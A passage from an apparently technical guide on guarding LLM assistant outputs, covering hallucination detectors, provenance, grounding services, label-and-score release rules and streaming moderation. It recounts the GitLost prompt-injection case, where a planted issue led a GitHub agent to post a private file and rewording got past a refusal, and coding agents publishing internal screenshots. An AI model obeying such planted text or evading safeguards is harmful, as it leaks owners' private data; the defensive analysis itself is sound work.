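A guard can also send the request, the sources and the draft to another LLM and ask whether the sources support the draft. In Sinha's tests on the first of those datasets, GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers. The embedding-based check had caught more hallucinations, but when Sinha loosened it to catch the same share as GPT-4o-mini, it still wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

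*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several biases that earlier work had found in LLM judges, including a preference for long answers, overly generous scores and sensitivity to the order of two answers. The paper's method uses a small set of human ratings to estimate how features such as length shift a judge's scores away from people's, and then removes that shift. The shop could ask its staff to rate a sample of replies to supply those ratings.

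A judge may also apply a broader standard than the developer intended. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that one general-purpose model counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, also raised too many alarms, of which only 36% to 57% were genuine. GPT-5 therefore reread every flagged answer and sorted it into one of five categories: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. The paper used this procedure to evaluate 2,989 answers, but a live guard could work the same way, and only flagged replies would have to wait for the second model. The shop would want that step for a reply such as "we can't discuss your address here", which is an appropriate refusal.

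### The accuracy and speed of current detectors

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares detectors on 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth benchmark, 34.9% of which contained unsupported material. In the paper's own detector, a second model, the observer, reads the sources, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. A simple classifier then estimates from the observer's internal activations whether the answer is unsupported. Because the observer needs only the text, the method also works when the answering model is available only through a company's servers.

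| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms (older hardware) |
| Small LLM as a judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms (separate machine) |
| LettuceDetect-large, which marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe with a larger observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large and the probe together | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

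F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of errors that the detector finds. The small judge had such a low F1 because it almost never reported a problem. LettuceDetect and the probe were trained on other RAGTruth answers and the judge was not, so its disadvantage might be smaller on the shop's tickets. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from the two models that made errors only about 10% of the time.

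All these delays are short enough to allow a check on every reply. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato et al., 2025) also found that small models trained for the task could match GPT-4o's accuracy while running orders of magnitude faster.

Entailment models without suitable training did poorly in several of these studies. MiniCheck was only moderately better than guessing. In Sinha's tests, a combination of two entailment models wrongly flagged 57% of faithful answers. Frias replaced the similarity guard with an entailment model and measured an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of texts but 0.533 on a separately written set. The shop would therefore learn more from a detector's results on the shop's own replies than from the general method behind the detector.

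Stronger models can perform much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) includes a test on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had identified 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other reviews. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20 but wrongly flagged 252 other reviews. With only 20 cases, the difference in recall between the two models is uncertain.

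Many evaluations assume that every claim a detector rejects is an error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked this assumption by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with retrieved passages from European heart disease guidelines. Of the 606 claims the verifier rejected, 284 (47%) were hallucinations, 235 were verifier mistakes, 50 reflected differences between sources, and 37 reflected differences between versions of a guideline.

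The verifier also missed many errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Yet an expert's review of 100 accepted claims suggested that only about 3% of accepted claims were wrong. These results are compatible because most claims were correct to begin with. A second verifier agreed with the first on 74% of decisions.

When the verifier rejected a claim, the system rewrote it and checked it again, so the results are relevant to any guard that retries. At the end, the verifier still rejected 76 claims, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Rewriting had introduced about a third of those errors. Masimov and colleagues nevertheless report that the process reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. A check that catches about 40% of errors in one run can't remove 90% of them, so the tenfold figure probably leaves out errors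 that the verifier missed.

### Finding the passage behind a claim

A reviewer can't tell from a score where to look. Asking the model which passage it used often gives an inadequate answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked models to name the relevant sentences, then repeated the original question with only those sentences as the source. GPT-4o's sentences led to the same answer in 74% of cases, and Gemini 2 Flash's in 53%.

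Lin and colleagues therefore make this repetition part of the definition. Let L be the model, T the full text, Q the question and A the answer, so that L(T, Q) = A. A passage P from T is a verifiable provenance of the answer if

L(P, Q) ≡ A

where ≡ means that the two answers are equivalent. P is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer. The search for a minimal passage has two phases:

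1. Divide the text into 20 blocks and rank them by their similarity to the question and answer. Add blocks in that order, asking the model again each time, until it gives an equivalent answer. If the best blocks are not enough, switch to a binary search over the ranking.
2. Try to remove sentences from the result. If the answer survives, double the number of sentences to remove next. After a failure, go back to one. Continue until no sentence can go.

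On five sets of questions, the recommended version found passages that made up 3% to 12% of the text. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took about 4 to 10 seconds. That would be slow in a live chat, particularly if a reply contained many claims, but a customer would hardly notice it on a public ticket.

The method shows which text is enough for the model to reach its answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper was published. The paper's reference list contained another work from the same year, and that entry alone was enough for the model to give the right year, even though it didn't support the answer. If the question asks for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, a minimal passage could be just the number 3. If the model already knows the answer, even an empty passage meets the definition.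 A person still has to read the passage, but it is short. If the assistant promises a refund within a day and the passage is the stranger's comment, a staff member will see the problem immediately.

### Semantic integrity constraints

Developers often scatter checks for consistency and support through their code, each with its own rules for handling failure. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes declaring these checks alongside the data request, just as a database schema can require every order to have a customer number. The paper divides the constraints into six classes and uses health-record processing as its main example.

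| Class | Example | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A birth date has the form YYYY-MM-DD | Ordinary code |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | An LLM for topics, ordinary code for fixed words |
| Grounding | Extracted lab results come from the patient's record | Exact matching for extracts, a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a suspected case of sepsis is valid | An LLM judge |
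| Relevance | An extracted history is medical, as requested, and not social | An LLM judge |
| Assertion | Every web address in a report works | Any test the developer supplies |

In this notation, the shop could write two rules for its replies:

```
ASSERT reply GROUNDED RETRY 1 ABORT ON FAIL
ASSERT reply EXCLUDES p'home address' RETRY 1 ABORT ON FAIL
```

The system would retry once after a failure and then stop. ABORT cancels the whole query. The alternatives are IGNORE, which drops the faulty record and continues with the others, and CONTINUE, which passes the faulty result on. CONTINUE would make little sense for a public reply, because the shop would publish text that had just failed its check. The shop can safely retry a step that writes text, but it must not retry one that pays a refund.

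The proposal places each check directly after the step that produced the data, so later steps do not build on a mistake. A grounding rule applies to the data and to everything it was derived from. Suppose the reception agent summarises a ticket incorrectly and the refunds agent bases its reply on the summary. A check that compared the reply only with the summary would find the reply fully supported. Lee and colleagues' rule would require the system to compare the summary with the ticket as well. The paper is a design proposal, and the accuracy of each check would still depend on the model used for it.

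### Amazon Bedrock and Azure

Amazon's grounding check returns one score for how well the sources support an answer and another for the answer's relevance. The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the service can block any answer that falls below either threshold. It accepts up to 100,000 characters of sources and 5,000 characters for the answer.

The check's default version, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and friendly phrases. The other version, Standard, allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting both thresholds at 0.7 in those cases. The same answer can score differently in the two versions, so AWS advises developers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. Keeping the same threshold after a switch might result in far more blocked replies, or far fewer.

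When Amazon's service scores an answer for relevance, it processes the answer in chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is. A reply that explains the refund and then adds the customer's home address would therefore pass.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a comparable service in Azure AI Content Safety. Its fast mode reports only whether an answer is grounded. A slower mode, which Microsoft recommends for development, explains which parts are not. Developers adjust the sensitivity by choosing a subject area (medical or generic) and a task (summarisation or question answering). The service is optimised for English. A preview feature can also rewrite unsupported statements to match the source.

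### Supported falsehoods and unsupported truths

A support score can only be as reliable as the sources. Suppose the stranger's comment claims that refunds now arrive within 24 hours, and the assistant repeats this. If the shop gives the guard both the comment and the help page as sources, the comment fully supports the reply. Under the formula that takes the best document for each sentence, the contradicting help page does not lower the score. *GSAR* points out that existing methods give all support equal weight, wherever it comes from.

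Amazon's service combines all the sources it receives and evaluates them together. It also exempts them from its other checks, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the developer marks the text both as a source and as content to check. The shop should therefore supply only the help page and its own records as sources, which it can select using the integrity labels.

An answer can match its source and still mislead. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%, but the source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024. The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%". This drops the date, so the user can't tell that the rate could be years out of date. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and current.

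The opposite error is to reject a true statement. A customer whose refund went out on Friday evening may ask on Sunday why it hasn't arrived, and the assistant may explain that many banks don't process payments at weekends. This is correct and useful, but neither the help page nor the order record mentions it. Amazon's check counts any new information as ungrounded, so it may block the reply. The shop could add a page of general facts like this to its sources, which would also let its staff decide which ones the assistant may state.

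## Combining labels and scores in one release decision

A secrecy label and a support score can lead to different release decisions for the same reply, so a guard that uses both needs a rule for combining them. In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows that shows the risk of judging a reply by its content alone.

### GitLost

In *GitLost*, Levi describes how Noma's researchers obtained a private file through a public comment. They tested a workflow in which an agent read the title and text of an issue whenever someone assigned it, then posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories (each holding one project's files), including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a routine note from a sales executive. It included a question about a private repository's README (its introductory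 file). The agent fetched that file and posted its contents in a comment that anyone could read.

GitHub had already warned in March that an attacker could make an agent hide credentials in public issues and comments. The detection job checks each buffered comment for leaked secrets, but GitHub uses "secrets" to mean credentials such as passwords and access tokens. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, the private README contained only a title and a few words calling the project a developer's test. A content check had little basis for flagging those words, because they would be harmless in a public README.

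Accounts differ on which defence failed. Levi writes that GitHub's guardrails should have prevented the leak, but that after repeated attempts, one rewording made the model reframe its output instead of refusing. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the original refusal to the agent's own model, while mcp.directory says the rewording got past the detection job. The workflow settings that mcp.directory quotes leave detection at its default, which is on. A detected threat or a failed job would have stopped the comment, so the job probably ran and found nothing serious enough to block.

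A secrecy label would have forbidden the comment regardless of its content, because the agent would have carried the private repository's tag after reading it, and a public issue may not receive tagged data. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026), the April documentation for the software between the agent and its tools, describes a setting that lists the secrecy tags each output channel accepts. If the agent may read one named private repository, the list names that repository. If the agent may read all repositories, the list is an asterisk, which accepts everything, so an agent with the widest access gets the loosest check on its output. The workflow in Noma's test had the asterisk.

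Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub, because the researchers had given the agent a token that could read private repositories, against GitHub's advice. A narrower token would have prevented the leak. But some agents need private data, as the shop's assistant needs customer records, and the system then has to control what data leaves it.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register and had not added the warning that Noma proposed for its documentation. A July version of GitHub's *MCP Gateway* lists two defaults, either of which might have stopped the leak. An agent working in a public repository can read only public ones, and the gateway enforces a rule about the visibility of each output channel. It is unclear whether GitHub introduced these defaults because of GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s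 AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma's advice to developers includes restricting what an agent can post publicly.

Content checks can miss a leak even when nobody is attacking. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their coding agents. According to Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, the developers had asked for before-and-after screenshots, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach a picture to a proposed code change. The agents instead put the screenshots in new public repositories and linked to them. Scanners that search for passwords read text, so they missed whatever the pictures showed. A label on the screenshot file would cover a picture as well as text, if the upload passed through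 the code that checks labels. Many of these uploads might have escaped a company's own checks, because 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username.

The opposite failure is a false reply that every reader is allowed to see, such as a promise of a refund in two days when the help page says ten. If the assistant has read only the ticket and the help page, the reply passes the exit test because both are public. Wang and colleagues call this an attributable hallucination, meaning that the record of the run shows which source the claim came from, but that source does not support it.

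### Three rules for combining the signals

A weighted sum is the obvious way to combine two numbers. Let L be 1 if the label permits delivery and 0 if it forbids it, and let S be the support score, between 0 and 1. With a weight w and a threshold t, the guard releases the reply if

w·L + (1 − w)·S ≥ t

Suppose the shop chooses w = 0.4 and t = 0.70. The guard then blocks a true and useful sentence about banks not processing payments at weekends, because no source mentions it. To let such replies through, the shop lowers the threshold t to 0.58. The table shows the results for four replies, using a support limit of 0.5 for the other two rules.

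| Reply | L | S | Weighted sum | Verdict at 0.58 | Both required | Label first, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds take ten days | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Release | Release | Release |
| Refunds take two days | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | Block | Block | Retry |
| Many banks don't process payments at weekends | 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | Release | Block | Ask staff if a retry doesn't help |
| The customer's home address | 0 | 0.98 | 0.59 | Release | Block | Remove |

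With the weighted sum, the filter now releases the reply containing the address. The reply's label adds nothing to the total, but its support score is high enough for the total to pass. That score is high because the reply copies the customer record exactly, which has no bearing on who may read the address.

The shop could choose safer numbers. A forbidden reply can score at most 1 − w, which is 0.6 here, so any threshold above 0.6 keeps the address private. At the original threshold of 0.70, a permitted reply needs a support score of at least (0.70 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5. The sum then gives the same results as a hard limit on labels followed by a support limit of 0.5. But a hard limit on labels still blocks forbidden replies if someone later changes the threshold. With the sum, someone who lowers the threshold to reduce complaints about blocked replies may not know that a threshold of 0.6 or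 below can release private data.

Requiring both signals to pass removes this danger. For a yes-or-no verdict on a single reply, the order of the two checks makes no difference. The third rule, which checks labels first and then applies scores to what remains, matters because the two failures call for different responses. A rewrite may correct a wrong deadline, and a staff member can confirm that a poorly supported statement is true, but neither gives the public a right to read the address. If both failures produce the same "blocked" message, a hurried employee may override them in the same way.

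Checking labels first also saves time, because comparing two lists of readers is almost instant, whereas a support model takes a noticeable fraction of a second for each answer. When the system has several drafts, it can discard the forbidden ones and then use the scores to choose among the rest.

### A procedure that works claim by claim

The following procedure applies the third rule to each claim in a draft and returns one verdict:

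```
decide(draft, request, sink, attempt):
    kept = []
    for claim in split(draft):
        if readers(sink) ⊆ readers(claim):
            kept.append(claim)

    if misleading(kept, draft) or not answers(kept, request):
        return RETRY if attempt == 1 else DENY

    for claim in kept:
        if support(claim, trusted_sources) < limit:
            return RETRY if attempt == 1 else ASK_APPROVAL

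    return ALLOW if kept == draft else REDACT

# If any step crashes or times out, the verdict is DENY.
```

Ordinary code makes the first decision, using the labels. Models may carry out the later steps, but their output cannot restore a removed claim. The integrity labels determine which sources are trusted, so the stranger's comment cannot serve as evidence. Private data can serve as evidence, so the refund tool's response can confirm a sentence that the shop is willing to publish.

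To label claims individually, the shop has to build the reply from parts with different inputs, because all sentences from one model call inherit the same label. One call can write the general explanation from only the ticket and the help page. Code can add one of the fixed sentences about refunds that the shop has approved for the public.

Suppose the first draft makes three claims: the shop has refunded the order, the money will arrive within two days, and the parcel went to a particular address. The label check removes the address. The other two claims answer the customer, but the help page contradicts the two-day estimate, so the verdict is RETRY. The second draft gives ten days and repeats the address. The label check removes the address again, and both remaining claims now have support, so the verdict is REDACT.

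A retry after a label failure must leave the private data out of the context, or the new draft will receive the same label. It must also reuse the existing tool results. If the second draft still contains a weak claim, a staff member sees the version without the private data and can approve only that version.

### Systems that use both kinds of evidence

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few systems that combine detailed provenance records with several kinds of check. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain from the first source to the final answer.

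*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to the procedure above. It protects teams of agents, where each step may look harmless on its own. For example, one agent reads a private file, a second rewrites it and a third emails it. Two of the system's seven labels mark protected sources (sensitive data and credentials), and four mark dangerous sinks (sending data outside, running privileged commands, executing code and destructive writes). The last marks attempts to override the system's instructions.

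An LLM attaches labels to the original request, and code copies them to every message and tool call. SafeFlow holds dangerous actions until it can examine the whole chain. Fixed rules then block any path from a protected source to an outside recipient. Other held actions go ahead only if the task requires them and the target is authorised. A model may cite a passage as evidence, but its explanation cannot remove a label.

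Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without a defence, 27.5% with the best of three earlier defences and 12.7% with SafeFlow. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from an average of 95% to about 91%. The researchers also paired each harmful task with a similar legitimate one, and counted a success only if the system blocked the harmful task and completed the legitimate one. SafeFlow succeeded on 79% of pairs on average, compared with 63% for the best earlier defence. It added 3.7 LLM calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

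When the researchers wrapped the harmful requests in known jailbreaks, phrasings meant to defeat a model's safety training, attack success against SafeFlow rose to between 19.1% and 32.3%. SafeFlow's rules are deterministic, but they depend on labels and summaries that an LLM produces, which probably explains much of the increase. The shop can avoid part of this dependence because its code can identify which database each record came from and attach the label without using a model.

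ProvenanceGuard starts from honest misunderstandings instead of attacks. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built it to examine each tool call before execution. Its evidence is the user's request, the tools' documentation, and the history of earlier calls and results. It asks three questions:

1. Does the chosen tool contribute to the request? If a user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends $30 to Daniel fails.
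2. Can the guard trace each argument, such as the amount or the recipient, to the context, and does the call address the request?
3. Does the request allow another reading that would lead to a different action? If a user says only to "handle" a payment request, paying it is one reading among several.

If the answers reveal a problem, the system can block the call and ask the user. She and her colleagues compared this with asking an LLM to judge each call, using ten models and two benchmarks. On runs that contained a misaligned action, the LLM judge had an error rate of 42.9% on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 1.8% for ProvenanceGuard. On WorkBench, the rates were 32.1% for the judge and 17.3% for ProvenanceGuard. On WorkBench runs that completed the user's task, the intervention rate fell from 30.5% to 12.8%, which is still about one successful run in eight.

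In this work, "provenance" means traceable support, and the guard's three inputs carry no trust labels. In the shop, the stranger's comment is part of the history, so an order number from it counts as traceable. The guard might still reject the call because the customer never mentioned that order, but if the customer's request is vague, the comment could supply the missing detail. An integrity label on each history item would let the guard exclude the comment.

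Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what reaches a guard after several agents have handled a claim. They used claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted, taken from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each claim passed through five agents, each of which wrote a "verified" summary for the next without new evidence. Depending on the condition, the agents passed on either plain text or a record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

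| Condition | Same meaning after agent 1 | Same meaning after agent 5 | Unsupported share after agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, same model throughout | 74.7% | 62.7% | 0.311 |
| Plain text, five different models | 93.5% | 31.3% | 0.590 |
| Record attached, same model throughout | 98.1% | 97.0% | 0.021 |

The unsupported share is the part of the output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports. In the chain of different models, most of the damage occurred at the handoff from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B, where the share of claims with the same meaning fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment does not show whether Mistral or its place in the chain caused the drop.

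The record's effect may also be smaller than the numbers suggest, because the task format changed too: the agent returned the claim in a fixed field, which makes it easier to copy than in a summary. All five models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters). An unsupported claim is still unsupported when its meaning is preserved, but an output guard benefits because the warning "unsupported" can arrive with the claim.

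At each of the five stages, between 84% and 94% of the agents' outputs reproduced the record correctly. If errors at different stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would have a correct record at all five. Code should therefore pass the record from one agent to the next, rather than relying on each model to copy it.

### False alarms in a million answers

Support scores make mistakes, and when bad answers are rare, most blocked answers are good ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad, and a guard catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A million answers include 1,000 bad ones, of which the guard blocks 950. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 good ones, or 9,990. The chance that a blocked answer is really bad is

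P(bad | blocked) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of bad answers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here the result is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%. If one answer in a hundred were bad, the same guard would be right about half the time. The shop could therefore apply a strict support check only to the kinds of reply that are wrong most often, such as those that promise a date or an amount.

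A second, slower check can reread the flagged answers. Suppose it catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the guard blocks only answers that both checks flag, the second check reads just 10,940 of the million. The table also includes a rule that blocks an answer if either check flags it, which requires running both on almost every answer. In the rows marked "half shared", the second check repeats half of the first check's mistakes.

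| Rule | Errors | Bad answers delivered | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | – | 50 | 9,990 |
| Block if both flag | Independent | 145 | 500 |
| Block if both flag | Half shared | 125 | 4,995 |
| Block if either flags | Independent | 5 | 59,441 |
| Block if either flags | Half shared | 25 | 54,945 |

If the two checks make independent errors, the second removes 95% of the first's false alarms, and 63% of blocked answers are bad. If they share errors, the second removes only half of the false alarms, and the share of blocked answers that are bad falls to 15%. Multiplying the two error rates is therefore misleading unless someone has measured how often the checks fail on the same texts.

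GitHub has specified a two-phase version of its detection job. The first phase uses no tools and may clear an output only if it finds no threat and returns a well-formed result. A suspected threat, an uncertain result or a technical failure sends the output to the second phase. This saves money without letting a broken first phase approve anything. But a bad output that the first phase confidently clears never reaches the second, which limits how much the whole system can catch.

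Errors are especially likely to coincide when the agent and the guard run on the same model, as they do by default in GitHub's workflows. The GitLost settings specified Claude Opus 4.6 for the agent and no separate model for detection. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot instead, but the default would have worked the same way. The same model therefore probably both decided to post the file and judged the comment. Owners can choose a different engine for detection, although models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes. A label check is a better complement because its errors come from wrong or overly broad labels and don't depend on how persuasive a text is.

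These rates also hold only if nobody is searching for the guard's mistakes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 20 variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Levi's team found its successful wording by trying one variation after another.

### After a failed check

Redaction can turn a true reply into a misleading one. Suppose the draft says, "We sent your refund, but your bank rejected it." The shop lets the public know that it sent a refund, but keeps the bank's rejection private. Removing the private part leaves "We sent your refund", which is true and fully supported by the payment record, but the customer will wait for money that isn't coming. A support check on the remaining words cannot find this problem, so the procedure above also compares them with the original draft. If the removed part changes what the rest implies, the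 whole sentence must be removed.

A retry has a subtler effect, because it gives a bad answer another chance to pass. Take the guard that catches 95% of bad answers. If the model keeps producing wrong answers and the guard's verdicts are independent, one of four drafts will pass 18.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draft. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the model can produce a correct answer:

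- If half of the rewrites are correct and the system retries until one passes, about 5% of the answers it delivers are wrong.
- If only one rewrite in twenty is correct, about 49% of the delivered answers are wrong.

The second case is likely when the context lacks the necessary fact, as when the assistant looked up the wrong order. Rewriting cannot supply that fact. A limit of one retry keeps the effect small, and a new lookup would be more useful than a third draft. Rewriting can also add errors, as it did in the cardiology experiment described earlier.

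Feedback from the guard has a similar drawback. If the guard reports that "two days" has no support, the model may consult the help page and write "ten days", or it may write "soon", which contradicts nothing but gives the customer very little information. The shop should therefore check that a rewritten reply still contains the kind of information the customer asked for.

Asking for approval works only while the system is still holding the output. GitHub's detection job can return a warning as well as a threat. If the agent has proposed a code change, the proposal still appears after a warning, but with a review requesting changes, so a person has to look at it before anyone merges it. A public comment has no merge step, so other people may read it before anyone sees the warning. In the shop, a doubtful reply should therefore wait in the buffer.

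Reviewing every alarm from the first check also takes staff about 365 hours per million answers, at two minutes per alarm. If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both to flag an answer reduces this to about 45 hours but lets 95 more bad answers through. The first check alone wrongly blocks about 10.5 good answers for every bad one it stops, so automatic blocking is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 10.5 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. That is plausible for a reply that promises the wrong amount of money but doubtful for one that gets the shop's opening hours wrong, so the shop can set a different support limit for each kind of answer.

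The wording of a refusal also needs care, because a refusal on a public ticket is visible to everyone and can reveal private information. If "we can't discuss this here" appears only when the customer record contains something sensitive, regular readers of the forum will learn what it means. The shop could instead email the full reply to the customer and post the same sentence on every ticket that involves an account, saying that it has emailed the details.

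## Checking an answer while it is being streamed

The claim-by-claim procedure needs a complete draft. Many chat products don't have one before delivery because they stream the answer, sending each word to the user's screen as the model writes it. A guard can stop the rest of a streamed answer, but it can't retry or redact the part the user has already read.

Streaming doesn't help with the public ticket, since the forum shows a reply only once the shop posts it. Suppose the shop also opens a private chat window for logged-in customers, who may give up if it stays empty for ten seconds. OpenAI warns developers that streamed answers are harder to moderate because partial answers may be harder to evaluate. A developer can request moderation scores along with a streamed answer, but they arrive only after the model has finished, which is too late to withhold any of the answer.

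### Four ways to release an answer

The system can hold the whole answer until a guard has checked it, release it in fixed-size chunks or sentence by sentence, or release each word immediately while a guard checks the text in parallel. If the system holds back b tokens at a time, the model writes v tokens per second and a check takes g seconds, the user waits b/v + g seconds for the first text. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second needs 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. If a check takes 0.1 seconds, the upper end of the 50 to 100 milliseconds that Microsoft gives for each intervention point in Foundry, the user waits 12.1 seconds when the system holds the whole answer.

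| Design | First text appears | Answer complete | Unchecked text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.1 s | 12.1 s | None |
| Chunks of 100 tokens | 2.1 s | 12.1 s | None |
| Sentences of 20 tokens | 0.5 s | 12.1 s | None |
| Release at once, check alongside | 0.02 s | 12.0 s | About 250 tokens |

The last figure assumes that the warning comes 1,000 characters late, as it can in Microsoft's service, and that a token is about four characters long. That is 42% of the answer, or five seconds of text.

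Releasing the answer one sentence at a time keeps most of the benefit of streaming. The guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the checks delay the end of the answer by only 0.1 seconds. This works as long as each check takes no longer than writing the next sentence, which takes 0.4 seconds here.

The case for streaming is weaker when the model is faster or the answer is shorter. At 200 tokens per second, the user would wait 3.1 seconds for the whole checked answer. A 60-token reply at the original speed would be ready in 1.3 seconds, so the shop could hold replies of that length until they have been checked.

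Checking smaller pieces also makes the guard process more tokens if it rereads the answer from the beginning at every check. For a 600-token answer, it processes 600 tokens when the system holds the whole answer, 2,100 with six chunks, 9,300 with thirty sentences and 180,300 if it checks after every token. Guards that check every token therefore usually keep a running state instead of rereading.

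"None" in the table means that a guard checks every word before the user sees it, but the guard has not yet checked what comes next. One chunk may end with "We can refund this order", and the next may begin with "only if the parcel is lost". NVIDIA describes a guardrails product that can detect violations spanning several chunks, but if the first chunk has already been sent, detection can stop only the rest.

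A filter that searches for exact text can avoid this problem with little delay. If the longest protected string has n characters, the filter always holds back the last n − 1 characters of the stream. Any protected string that includes an earlier character must already be complete, so the filter can detect it before releasing that character. For a 40-character home address, the filter holds back 39 characters, about ten tokens, which delays the text by 0.2 seconds.

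### Azure's two streaming modes

Azure OpenAI releases answers in chunks by default. According to Microsoft, the service collects text in a buffer, runs its content filters, and then either returns the chunk or blocks it with an error. It repeats this until the answer ends. Amazon Bedrock also buffers by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says buffering adds some delay but is more accurate than Bedrock's asynchronous mode.

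Azure's alternative, the asynchronous filter, sends each token immediately and checks the text in parallel. If it finds a violation, it stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. This could be too late for the shop, since a typical chat reply of 300 characters may be complete before the signal arrives.

Each report from the filter gives the range of characters it covers and a separate "check offset", the point up to which moderation is complete. In Microsoft's example of a blocked stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the text and then reports that a stretch of about 990 characters is free of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A second report flags protected text in the same stretch, and the service ends the stream. The check offset had not moved past the start of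 the stretch, so a client would have been wrong to treat the first report as clearance.

In Microsoft's example of a harmless answer, the last filter report comes after the message indicating that the model has finished. A client that stops listening at that message misses the filter result for the end of the answer.

Microsoft (2023) initially limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers because harmful passages might reach users. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as generally available to all customers. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot remove text after displaying it. The asynchronous filter suits internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers may not cover protected material that the filter flags retroactively.

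### Training a guard on unfinished text

Guards trained on complete answers often misjudge partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several models to recognise harmful answers and then ran them token by token on the same kind of answer. The largest model wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it saw them whole and 36.8% when it judged them as each token arrived.

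Their remedy was to train on partial text. They assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had an LLM mark the harmful sentences. Software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless. The resulting guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained on these word labels and on the label of the whole answer. Training also penalises it when its two predictions disagree, for example when it labels an answer harmful but none of the words in it.

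The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens. In the 600-token example, that would be 108 tokens, or about two seconds of text. The user would already have seen this text unless the system also used a buffer. The monitor may do worse on a real service's traffic because the test answers came from the same collection as the training data and because the word labels are crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

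An operator can make the monitor less sensitive by having it wait for k harmful tokens before stopping the answer, though this lets more harmful words through. As Li and colleagues raised k, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

A rule like this is necessary because a guard that judges every token has many chances to make a mistake. If each judgement had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 600-token answer would have a 45% chance of triggering at least one. If the guard instead judged each of 30 sentences once, the chance would be 3%. Judgements on successive tokens are far from independent, so the gap is smaller in practice, but it explains why designers of token-level guards rarely act on a single alarm.

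### Detecting harm or predicting it

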